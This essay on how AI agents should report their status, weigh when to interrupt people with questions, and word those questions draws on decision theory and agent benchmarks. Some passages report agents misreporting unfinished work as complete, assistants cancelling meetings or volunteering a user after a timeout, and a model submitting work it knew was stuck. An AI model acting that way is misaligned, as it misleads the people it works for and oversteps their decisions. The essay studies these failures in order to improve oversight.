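| Working | That they can leave the agent alone, that the work is progressing, and when the agent will next need them | "I've merged 1,400 of 2,000 records. I'll ask for your approval before I email anyone." |
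| Blocked | What has stopped the work, who can fix it, and whether the agent will try again | "I can't open the support desk's list because someone is editing it. I'll try again every five minutes." |
| Waiting for an answer | Which decision is theirs, and what the agent will do until they reply | "Which list has the better addresses? Until you answer, I'll use the shop's, and I can change that later." |
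| About to do something irreversible | What the agent will do, whom it will affect, and that it needs their approval | "I'm ready to email 312 customers. I can't take the emails back, so I won't send any until you approve." |
| Finished | What the agent did, what it left undone or unchecked, and that it has stopped | "I merged the lists and sent 312 emails. Four bounced, and I haven't looked for other addresses." |

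An agent may be idle because it is blocked, for example by a locked file, or because it is waiting for its owner to answer a question. The owner needs to respond differently in each case. An owner who mistakes a locked file for a question will look for something to answer, and one who mistakes a question for a technical fault may leave it for someone else to fix.

An agent also needs to make a question before an irreversible step look different from an ordinary one, so the owner can tell which questions will hold up the work until answered.

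An agent can be working and waiting at the same time. For example, it may continue merging records under a provisional rule while it waits for the person to answer a question about addresses. A single label such as "working" would hide the question. The display therefore needs to show what the agent is doing and what it needs from the person in separate places.

The harness can show some of an agent's states without relying on the model, since it can detect whether a tool is running or a permission prompt is open. But it can't detect whether an agent that has stopped is finished or needs more context, so the person depends on the model's last message for that.

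### When the status is false

A signal helps only if it is true. In the car experiment, the researchers scripted both versions of the assistant to succeed at every task, yet participants rated the one that gave updates as more reliable. Updates can evidently increase people's trust in an assistant even when it performs no better. An agent that gave fluent but wrong updates might gain trust in the same way, at least until somebody checked its work.

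A false report of completion is especially harmful because the owner takes back control with a mistaken belief about the work. Suppose a tool fails when the agent has merged 1,400 of the 2,000 records, and the agent reports that the merge is complete. Believing the new list is whole, the owner might delete the old files, tell the support desk to switch over, or approve the emails. An honest report that the agent was blocked at record 1,400 would also have returned control, but it would have given the owner a reason to decide differently. Records of agent failures show that agents do sometimes report unfinished work as done.

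A false signal can also keep the owner waiting all afternoon for nothing, for example if an animation keeps spinning after the program has crashed. If the agent says it is waiting for approval but a timer will release the emails after an hour, the owner will think they have time to check the list when they don't.

Developers can base these signals on the work itself rather than on the model's account of it. For example, software can count the merged records in the file and take the number of emails from the mail service's log. It can also show the time of the last completed action, so that people can see when an agent has frozen. Logs can't show whether the address rule was sensible, so a report of finished work should separate what the agent checked from its unverified judgments.

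An agent could also apply Skantze and Irfan's idea by checking its own messages for places where it seems to give up the turn by accident. It might then replace "Merge finished" with "Merge finished, no emails sent, waiting for your approval", which is much harder to misread.

### Updates as interruptions

Each of these messages also takes some of the person's attention. In the car study, some participants found spoken updates annoying during a podcast or tiring with a passenger in the car, and preferred a single summary at the end. Others wanted the updates even with music playing. Many participants asked for an easy way to mute them. Kirmayr and colleagues warn that updates may interfere with a person's task when both use the same channel, as when a writing assistant sends text to someone who is writing.

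They also limit their advice to tasks lasting up to about a minute, because they expect a steady flow of updates over many minutes to overwhelm people. Their participants had just made a request and were waiting for the result, whereas the owner of the customer lists has gone back to serving customers. Over half an hour, an update every five seconds would mean 360 messages, and the owner could easily miss the one that requires a decision.

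This is a good objection to messages that make a sound or appear on the owner's phone, but a weaker one to a line of text the owner can read at any time. An agent on a long task could report routine progress on such a line and send an alert only when it has finished, is blocked by a problem it can't fix, or needs an answer or approval for an irreversible action. If the alerts were reliable, the owner wouldn't need to keep checking the screen.

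The drawback is that an owner who never looks at the progress line won't notice a bad address rule while the agent is applying it. A different short sound for each kind of alert might at least save the owner a walk to the computer. Kirmayr and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which such simple cues reduced mental effort in repetitive tasks and still carried useful information. Kirmayr's group leaves open how long a task must run before an agent should stop trying to hold a person's attention and move into the background.

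## When a question is worth the interruption

An alert that needs an answer takes the owner of the customer lists away from the shop, perhaps over something the agent could have guessed. Asking when the agent should have gone ahead is over-escalation, and acting on something consequential without asking is under-escalation. An agent that tries to avoid only one of these errors will make the other, so it has to weigh the disruption of asking against the harm of a wrong guess.

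### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz developed a way to make this comparison at Microsoft in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may start, take over or hand back work.

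Horvitz began with two options, acting and not acting. Since the user may or may not want the appointment, there are four possible outcomes, and each has a value, or utility, between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

$$EU(\text{act}) = p \, u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \, u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

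$$EU(\text{don't act}) = p \, u(\text{don't act, wanted}) + (1-p) \, u(\text{don't act, unwanted})$$

Let $B$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants the appointment, which is the difference between the two "wanted" utilities. Let $H$ be the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, which is the difference between the two "unwanted" ones. The options are equally good when $pB = (1-p)H$, and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

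$$p^* = \frac{H}{B+H}$$

LookOut should act only when the probability is above this threshold. The threshold is 50% if an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 90% if the harm is nine times the good. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unexpected calendar window then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if LookOut fails to help.

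Asking is a third option, besides acting and doing nothing. It usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but less good than doing what the user wanted. Suppose LookOut scores 1 whenever it makes the right choice, 0 for an unwanted appointment and 0.5 for failing to offer a wanted one, and that asking always scores 0.9. Without the option to ask, LookOut should act when the probability that the user wants an appointment is above 67%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and act above 90%. More annoying questions score lower, which shrinks the middle range, and if asking scores less than about 0.67 it is never the best choice.

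Users could set LookOut's utilities or thresholds themselves. If a user ignored a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The length of the wait depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help. Disappearing was safe because an email program can always do nothing. An agent at step 12 of a merge can't disappear, because the owner is expecting a finished list.

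### What a question costs the owner

At step 12 the agent has to choose between conflicting addresses. Suppose it is 80% confident that the shop's list is more up to date, and that a wrong choice would mean redoing the merge, which takes 60 minutes. Answering a question would take the owner 3 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. Guessing would waste 20% of 60 minutes on average, or 12 minutes, so the agent should ask.

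If a mistake would waste 60 minutes and a question would take 3, guessing is better only when the agent is more than 95% confident, since the expected loss from guessing is then less than 3 minutes. This is Horvitz's threshold between asking and acting.

An answer can be worth at most those 12 minutes. The value of information, as decision theorists call it, is how much better the agent can expect to do with the answer than without it. That value is lower if the owner might be wrong too. If the owner would choose the worse list 10% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 9 minutes (6 from wrong answers and 3 for the question), which is still less than the 12 from guessing. At 15%, asking is no better than guessing.

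The calculation treats all minutes as equal, but an hour of the agent's time may matter much less to the owner than an hour of their own behind the counter. If the agent can redo the merge unattended, and the owner values a minute of its time at a tenth of their own, the expected loss from guessing is only 1.2 minutes. The agent should then guess and leave a note of the rule it chose, since the loss stays small only if someone notices a mistake before the emails go out.

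Whether the agent should ask also depends on how quickly the owner will reply. Suppose the reply will take 30 minutes, and a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of work. If the agent asks and then waits, it loses 33 minutes, including 3 for the question, which is worse than guessing. If it asks and keeps merging under a provisional rule, it will have done at most 30 minutes of work that might need redoing when the answer arrives. With a 20% chance of having to redo that work, the expected loss is at most 9 minutes, including the 3 for the question.

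The emails are different because the agent can't redo them. Suppose the apologies and lost business from emailing the wrong customers would be equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, and the agent is again 80% confident.

| What the agent does | Expected cost if the owner replies at once | Expected cost if the reply takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Merges without asking | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Asks about the merge and stops | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
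| Asks about the merge and continues | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Sends the emails without asking | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Asks about the emails and holds them | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

A half-hour wait is too long for a merge that the agent can redo, but well worth it for the emails.

If the agent is 99% confident, though, the expected loss from sending the emails falls to 10 minutes, so by this calculation it should send them rather than wait half an hour. That result depends heavily on whether the agent's confidence is accurate. If it is right only 90% of the time when it claims 99%, the real expected loss is 100 minutes. A fixed rule against sending emails without approval causes some unnecessary waits, but it protects the owner when the agent is overconfident.

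### Planning for a person who doesn't answer

In the cases so far, the owner has always replied eventually. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe what happened when people didn't. Their research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software assistant named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. It contacted its user through a computer, phone or handheld device.

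An early version of the assistant Friday learned from users' past choices what to do and which decisions to leave to them. When it left a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time at meetings because an absent person's assistant was still waiting to hear whether that person would come.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday decided for itself. This helped, but it also led to some dramatic failures. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, partly because the time ran out and partly because it had overgeneralized from a few examples. Tambe's assistant also cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another failure was less drastic but probably more irritating. An assistant postponed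 a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but it didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The time limit stopped Friday from waiting forever, but it did not make Friday better at the decision. Friday had asked because the user was likely to know more, and after five minutes of silence it still had less information than the user.

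Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan for who should decide, in what order and for how long, and how the agent should gain more time. They write H for handing the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide and D for a delay or other change to the arrangements. H(5)A means the agent asks the person, waits five minutes and then decides itself. ADH means the agent tries to decide, postpones the activity if it can't do so in time, and finally asks the person.

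To compare strategies, they combine the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment and the cost of waiting. For a strategy that asks the person, waits until time $T$ and then lets the agent decide, the expected utility is:

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt \; + \; \left(1 - \int_0^T P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T) - W(T)]$$

Here $P(t)$ describes how likely a reply is at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the loss from waiting until $t$. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where none does.

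The formula also helps set the time limit. If the quality of each party's decision doesn't change over time, waiting another minute is worthwhile when the chance of a reply in that minute, multiplied by the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's, is greater than the loss from the delay. For the address rule, an answer saves 12 minutes of expected loss and takes 3 minutes of the owner's time, a net gain of 9 minutes. If the agent has stopped work and each minute of delay counts as a one-minute loss, it should keep waiting only while the chance of a reply in the next minute is above one in nine. For the emails, the net gain is 197 minutes, so a chance above one in 197 is enough.

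This shortcut works best when the chance of a reply falls steadily after the question appears. If the owner always checks messages at closing time, a reply may be very unlikely for two hours and then very likely. The agent would have to weigh the whole two-hour wait against the gain, instead of giving up after the first unpromising minute.

Planning ahead is even more important when an assistant can postpone a meeting. Each postponement forces everyone to change their plans, regardless of its length, but makes waiting for the decision less harmful. One long postponement may therefore be better than many short ones. An assistant that plans only five minutes ahead can't discover this, which explains the 50 postponements.

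The new version ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. The researchers report that these decisions were consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system in their own office. Although the system modeled the downsides of its choices in detail, some users still wanted rules that its calculations couldn't override, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or insist on making certain decisions themselves.

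The owner of the customer lists could use a different strategy for each decision. For the address rule, the agent might ask, do other work for ten minutes, and then adopt a provisional rule if the owner hasn't replied. For the emails, it might ask and wait until closing time. If the owner still hasn't replied, it would postpone the emails until the next morning, tell the support desk about the delay and ask again. This strategy never lets the agent send the emails on its own authority, so they stay on hold until the owner replies.

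### Scheduling checks through a long task

An agent that detects no uncertainty won't ask a question, even if it has been making the same mistake since step 12. Scheduled checks can catch such mistakes, but checking every step would take the owner as long as doing the merge by hand.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When people found a mistake in a result, they usually read through the work from the beginning to find where it started. They then told the agent how to correct that step and waited while it redid everything from there. The researchers call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

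They built a model that places checks where they minimise the total expected time. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check at step $j$. Let $V_j$ be the shortest expected time from step $j$ to the end. The expected time from step $i$ to the end is then:

$$E_{ij} = C + P(\text{no error})\,V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P(\text{first error at } m)\,(D_m + F_m + R_m + V_{m-1})$$

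The person always spends time $C$ confirming the result at step $j$. If everything is right, they go on to the rest of the task. If the first error is at step $m$, they read each step up to it ($D_m$), explain the correction ($F_m$) and wait for the agent to redo the work from there to step $j$ ($R_m$). The sum covers every possible position of the first error. A program starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best position for each earlier check.

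Whether it is faster to check after each step or only at the end can depend on the agent's accuracy. Suppose two steps remain, confirming takes 10 seconds, reading a step during diagnosis takes 5 and redoing a step takes 20. This excludes the time to explain a correction, which the person needs wherever the checks are. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a single check at the end takes 20.5 seconds on average, compared with 27.8 for a check after each step. If it gets each step right only 60% of the time, checking after each step is faster, averaging 66.7 seconds compared with 72 for a single check at the end.

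The model rests on three main assumptions:

- People can clearly tell a correct result from an incorrect one.
- They don't know the task well enough to skip straight to the mistake.
- An early error spoils later work.

The merge fits the last of these well, because one bad rule affects every later record. It fits the first less well, because when two lists disagree, the owner may have to call the customer to find out which address is current.

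To test the model, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university to supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. The researchers kept the agents' speed constant and planted realistic errors early, midway or late in the tasks. Every participant tried each kind of task both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end, and also did one trial without an error.

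With intermediate checks, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. People spent more time confirming results but saved even more time on diagnosing errors and redoing work. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

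These results support checking early, but not necessarily at the model's exact positions. The study compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so a simple check halfway through might have worked as well. Errors were also far more common than they would be with a reliable agent. The participants were already watching the screen, so a check took a few seconds of their attention, whereas the shop owner would have to stop serving a customer.

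The model counts only lost time, so it treats an email sent to the wrong person as a few seconds of extra work, just like a mistake in a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

A question can also come too late to be useful. In May 2026, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They used 84 task variants from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection that its creators made by removing facts from complete instructions. Each variant lacks one or more of four kinds of information:

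- **Goal:** what the agent should produce, such as a mailing list or a set of accounts.
- **Constraint:** a rule or limit, such as leaving out customers who have closed their accounts.
- **Input:** where to find the data, such as which of several files holds the support desk's list.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as who "the team" is.

The tasks came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of tests: MCP-Atlas for using online tools, TheAgentCompany for simulated office work, and SWE-Bench Pro for repairing real software. The researchers ran each variant with the full instructions, with the fact missing throughout, and with the fact supplied after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The fact arrived in a message beginning "By the way", and the agent couldn't ask for it. The researchers did 6,048 of these runs, using four models released in late 2025: GPT-5.2,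 Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

The researchers expected an answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on it. If $C(t)$ is the share of actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing fact, the value of an answer at that time is at most:

$$VOI(t) \le VOI(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

A missing goal should matter early because it affects almost everything the agent does, while a missing input affects only the steps that use the data. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

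| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
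| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work almost restored full performance, but by 70% the benefit was gone. Information about inputs still helped a little at the halfway point. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning a CSV file, but agents that weren't told this chose a different format. When told at 10%, they used CSV from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard several actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. By contrast, agents that didn't know which database table held the customer records could often find it by looking.

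An MCP-Atlas task usually takes only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through means after the first or second action. The results are good evidence that an agent should settle the goal almost immediately in a short task, but they don't show that it has only six minutes to do so in an hour-long one. The goal figures also come from a small sample of 18 task-model pairings.

Gulati and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but their own results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a missing constraint 90% of the way through a task succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% when they never learned it. Late information about goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, late information about inputs seemed to hurt, with success falling from 33% to 25%, but that is a difference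 of about two cases out of 28.

On TheAgentCompany, the timing of answers made little difference, largely because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. They never succeeded on the tasks with missing constraints. Late answers there still meant more wasted effort. The share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% at 90%, although some of those actions may have been useful exploration.

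Before it starts on the customer lists, the agent should find out whether the owner wants one address per customer or a record of every address. It can look for the right support-desk file before asking the owner where to find it. If the owner remembers at step 35 that some customers have closed their accounts, the agent should still accept the correction, because no email has gone out.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions whenever they liked. They used seven tasks from TheAgentCompany and told the agents that important information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, and its first question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

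Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of these models asked at the best time. The first questions were late by the standard of MCP-Atlas, but these sessions used a different benchmark, on which the timing of goal information had made no reliable difference, so earlier questions might not have helped much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2, although it asked less often and later. Better questions could explain this, but so could other differences between the models.

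### Whether agents know what they need to ask

Asking more often helps when an agent lacks something important. Pu and colleagues tested this on the full *LHAW* collection of 285 variants, running agents on each one several times. They called a variant "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed without the missing fact, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out the fact themselves. An agent should ask in outcome-critical cases but not in benign ones.

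On MCP-Atlas, access to a simulated user raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78% and GPT-5.2's from 42% to 74%. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, against 73% for Opus 4.5, and gained about half as much from each question. But frequent questions were sometimes worthwhile. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, though it had started higher, at 79%.

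Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked fewer questions when the researchers told it the user was busy. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the executive.

Whether the extra 142 questions were worthwhile depends on how much the work matters. At 3 minutes each, they would take 1.4 minutes of the user's time per attempt and raise the score by 8.9 points. If the score reflects the value of the work, the extra questions are worthwhile when a fully completed task is worth more than about 16 minutes of the user's time. Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to the user's time, so their measure of gain per question is not enough to decide this.

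Removing facts from instructions tests only some of the gaps an agent will meet, because others become apparent only once it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) introduced 300 programming and database tasks with 1,131 such gaps, called blockers. A blocker can be a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about the blockers.

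The benchmark scores both how many blockers the agent resolves (recall) and what share of its questions are relevant (precision):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The formula gives a low score if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it would score 14.5%.

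The models available in April did well when they had all the information from the start, but badly when they had to decide what to ask. The table shows how often they solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
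| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of one category of failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. An agent therefore needs to notice when something is missing and treat that as a reason to ask.

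Trinh and colleagues also tested whether agents could ask everything in advance. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not look at the database, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent should still settle the goal at the start, but it often has to explore before it knows what else to ask. The customer-list agent, for example, can't ask about conflicting addresses until it has found some. It should therefore do the quick, reversible exploration first, then ask what it can before it builds much on an assumption.

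The researchers showed that training can improve this judgment. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each relevant question and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward for the share of blockers it had found. Even without that final reward, a question would be worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model became better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa.

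The harness also matters, so the same model may ask too few questions in one product and enough in another. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., May 2026) tested the same kind of task in commercial coding agents, which made little use of their built-in tools for asking questions. Some of the software discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work. Stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 7% to 53%. Similar changes raised the rate for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better when the researchers stopped allowing it to skip questions that the existing code might answer.

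Newer models have closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra had 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.00. The best combined success rate in April was about 24%. The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but GPT-5.4's 9.67 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 4.33 are close to their April success rates and far below their Ask-F1 scores, which suggests that the scores are success rates. Part of the improvement may come from changes in testing, since Claude Opus 4.6 now has 38.33. But the leading models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, so April's failures are no longer a good guide to what the best agents can do.

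A high score on HiL-Bench still doesn't show that an agent can judge when a question is worth an interruption. Every blocker in the benchmark prevents the agent from completing the task correctly, so making a reasonable guess is never better than asking. The simulated person also replies immediately and is never busy with a customer. An agent could score very well and still call the owner out of the shop over a choice it could easily reverse, or have no plan for the emails if the owner didn't come.

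## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

Once the agent decides to ask the owner about the conflicting addresses, it has to word the question. "Can you clarify the addresses?" and "Should I keep the shop's address when the lists disagree?" would both bring the owner back to the screen, but the first would take much longer to answer. Wording can also steer the owner towards one answer or leave it unclear who is supposed to decide.

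### From "huh?" to a proposed answer

Conversation analysts call the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding "repair". For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed informal conversations between relatives and friends in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

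People in all 12 languages used the same three kinds of question, which made up 92% of cases on average. They could show that something was wrong without saying what ("Huh?"), ask about one part ("Who?"), or suggest what the speaker meant and ask for confirmation ("You mean Tuesday?"). The agent could ask about the customer lists in the same three ways:

| Kind of question | The agent's version | What the owner has to do |
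|---|---|---|
| Open | "I'm having trouble with the addresses. Can you clarify?" | Find out what the trouble is, then solve it |
| About one part | "The lists give different addresses for some customers. Which list should I use?" | Choose a list |
| A proposed answer | "When the lists disagree, I'd keep the shop's address, because the shop delivers to it. Is that right?" | Confirm or correct |

After "huh?", the speaker usually has to repeat the whole remark. After "who?", they can supply just the missing part, and after a correct guess they only have to say "yeah". A more specific question therefore shifts work from the person answering to the person asking.

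Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people ask the most specific question they can, although "huh?" would take them less effort. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not observe how much each listener had understood. They estimated that listeners used an open question such as "huh?" 39% of the time in ordinary conditions, but 76% of the time when they had been busy with something else and 78% when there was noise. If the first question didn't solve the problem, the next one was open less than 20% of the time, as one would expect if people say "huh?" mainly when they have caught too little to ask anything more specific.

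An agent rarely has a good reason to ask an open question like "huh?", because it has the owner's exact words. It also tends to ask long after the owner wrote them. In the recordings, people asked open questions much less often when other talk had come between the problem and the question, probably because "huh?" normally refers to whatever someone has just said. If the agent asks "Can you clarify?" at step 11, the owner can't tell whether it means the request, the plan or something in the files. The agent should name the problem, preferably with an example: "The shop lists Ana Silva's address as Mill Road, but the support desk lists it as Station Street."

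A vague question is riskier in writing than in speech because the other person can easily leave it unanswered. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often started repairs that nobody completed.

These were all exchanges between people, so advice for agents is an extrapolation. The point about the owner's effort should carry over, since the owner has the same problem to solve whoever asks. But people have a reason to keep their questions short, because producing them takes effort. The proposed answers in the recordings averaged 13 characters. An agent can write three paragraphs of background with almost no effort, and the owner then has to read them.

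### Questions that lean towards one answer

A proposed answer is quick to confirm, so people can easily confirm it without thinking. In the earlier calculation, guessing about the lists would lose an expected 12 minutes, because the agent was wrong 20% of the time. Asking would lose an expected 9 minutes if the owner were wrong 10% of the time.

Now suppose the agent asks "I'll use the shop's list, OK?" and the owner says yes automatically half the time. Those answers have the agent's 20% error rate, which brings the overall rate to 15%. The expected time lost rises to 12 minutes, no better than if the agent had guessed. The agent should propose an answer when it has good reasons for one, and state those reasons so the owner can challenge them. Otherwise, it should ask "Which list?"

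A single word in a question may be enough to change the answer. Patients often see a doctor with several concerns and leave without having discussed them all. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested two ways of asking about further concerns. They recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Patients listed their concerns on a survey before their visits, which the researchers filmed to see which concerns the doctors addressed.

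Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask once a patient had described the main problem. Some asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The others asked the same question but replaced "anything" with "something".

Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with ordinary visits. The results for "anything else" were not reliably different from those of ordinary visits. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce...*, a US government summary, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" and 53% to "anything else". Neither question made visits longer. Patients also didn't raise more concerns that were missing from their surveys, which suggests that "something else"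 helped them mention what was already on their minds instead of prompting them to think of more.

The usual explanation is that English speakers associate "any" with negative statements. They say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a question with "any" sounds as if the asker expects a "no".

A later British trial did not find the same difference. *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, by Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, reports on 320 patients recorded with 21 doctors, who asked about "any other concerns" or "some other concerns" or consulted as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to the number of concerns that patients raised. But only nine of the 252 patients with complete data left without raising everything they had planned to, so a better question could have improved very little. "Are there some other concerns?" is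 also less natural English than "Is there something else?" The trial was designed mainly to test whether a larger one would be practical. Its result weakens the case for a general rule about "some" and "any" but does not overturn the American result.

Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of a doctor's question may matter more than its exact wording. *Agenda-Setting Revisited* (Robinson, Tate and Heritage, 2016) found that patients raised further items more often when doctors asked questions such as "Any other concerns?" early in a visit than when they asked late.

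If the same bias applies to agents, two questions that look like opposites could lead to the same action. The easy answer is "no" to "Anything you want to change before I send the emails?" and "yes" to "Shall I send the emails?", and both answers let the agent send them. "Which addresses would you like to check before I send?" would make it easier to hold them back. The timing result suggests asking at the start of the task, "Is there something you'd like me to check with you before I email anyone?"

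But better wording can only bring out concerns the person already has. The patients had written theirs down an hour or a few minutes earlier, whereas an owner who hasn't looked at the merged list has no concerns to raise. So the agent needs to show the owner what might be wrong, for example by listing the customers whose new address comes from the older record.

### Approval prompts built for "yes"

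An approval prompt usually appears when the agent is ready to continue, so answering "no" creates more work for the person than answering "yes". If most of the agent's requests are harmless, the person also learns that "yes" is nearly always right. Anthropic introduced plan mode because users sometimes stop paying attention when a task needs dozens of approvals.

To measure how often people approve requests without reading them properly, researchers could mix in a few bad requests that people would refuse if they read them, and count how many are approved. The overall approval rate is a poor measure of this habit, because a careful person working with a good agent would also approve nearly everything.

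The habit of approving requests without reading them matters most when the action is irreversible. The earlier estimate of 3 minutes for asking about the emails assumed that the owner would catch any mistake. If the owner approves half of all requests unread, the expected loss rises to 103 minutes. That is still less than the 200 minutes for sending without asking, but asking prevents only about half the loss it would if the owner read every request.

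People want to be asked before an agent sends an email. For *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. All 20 objected, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, the email task averaged 4.65 and the other four between 2.40 and 2.85. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

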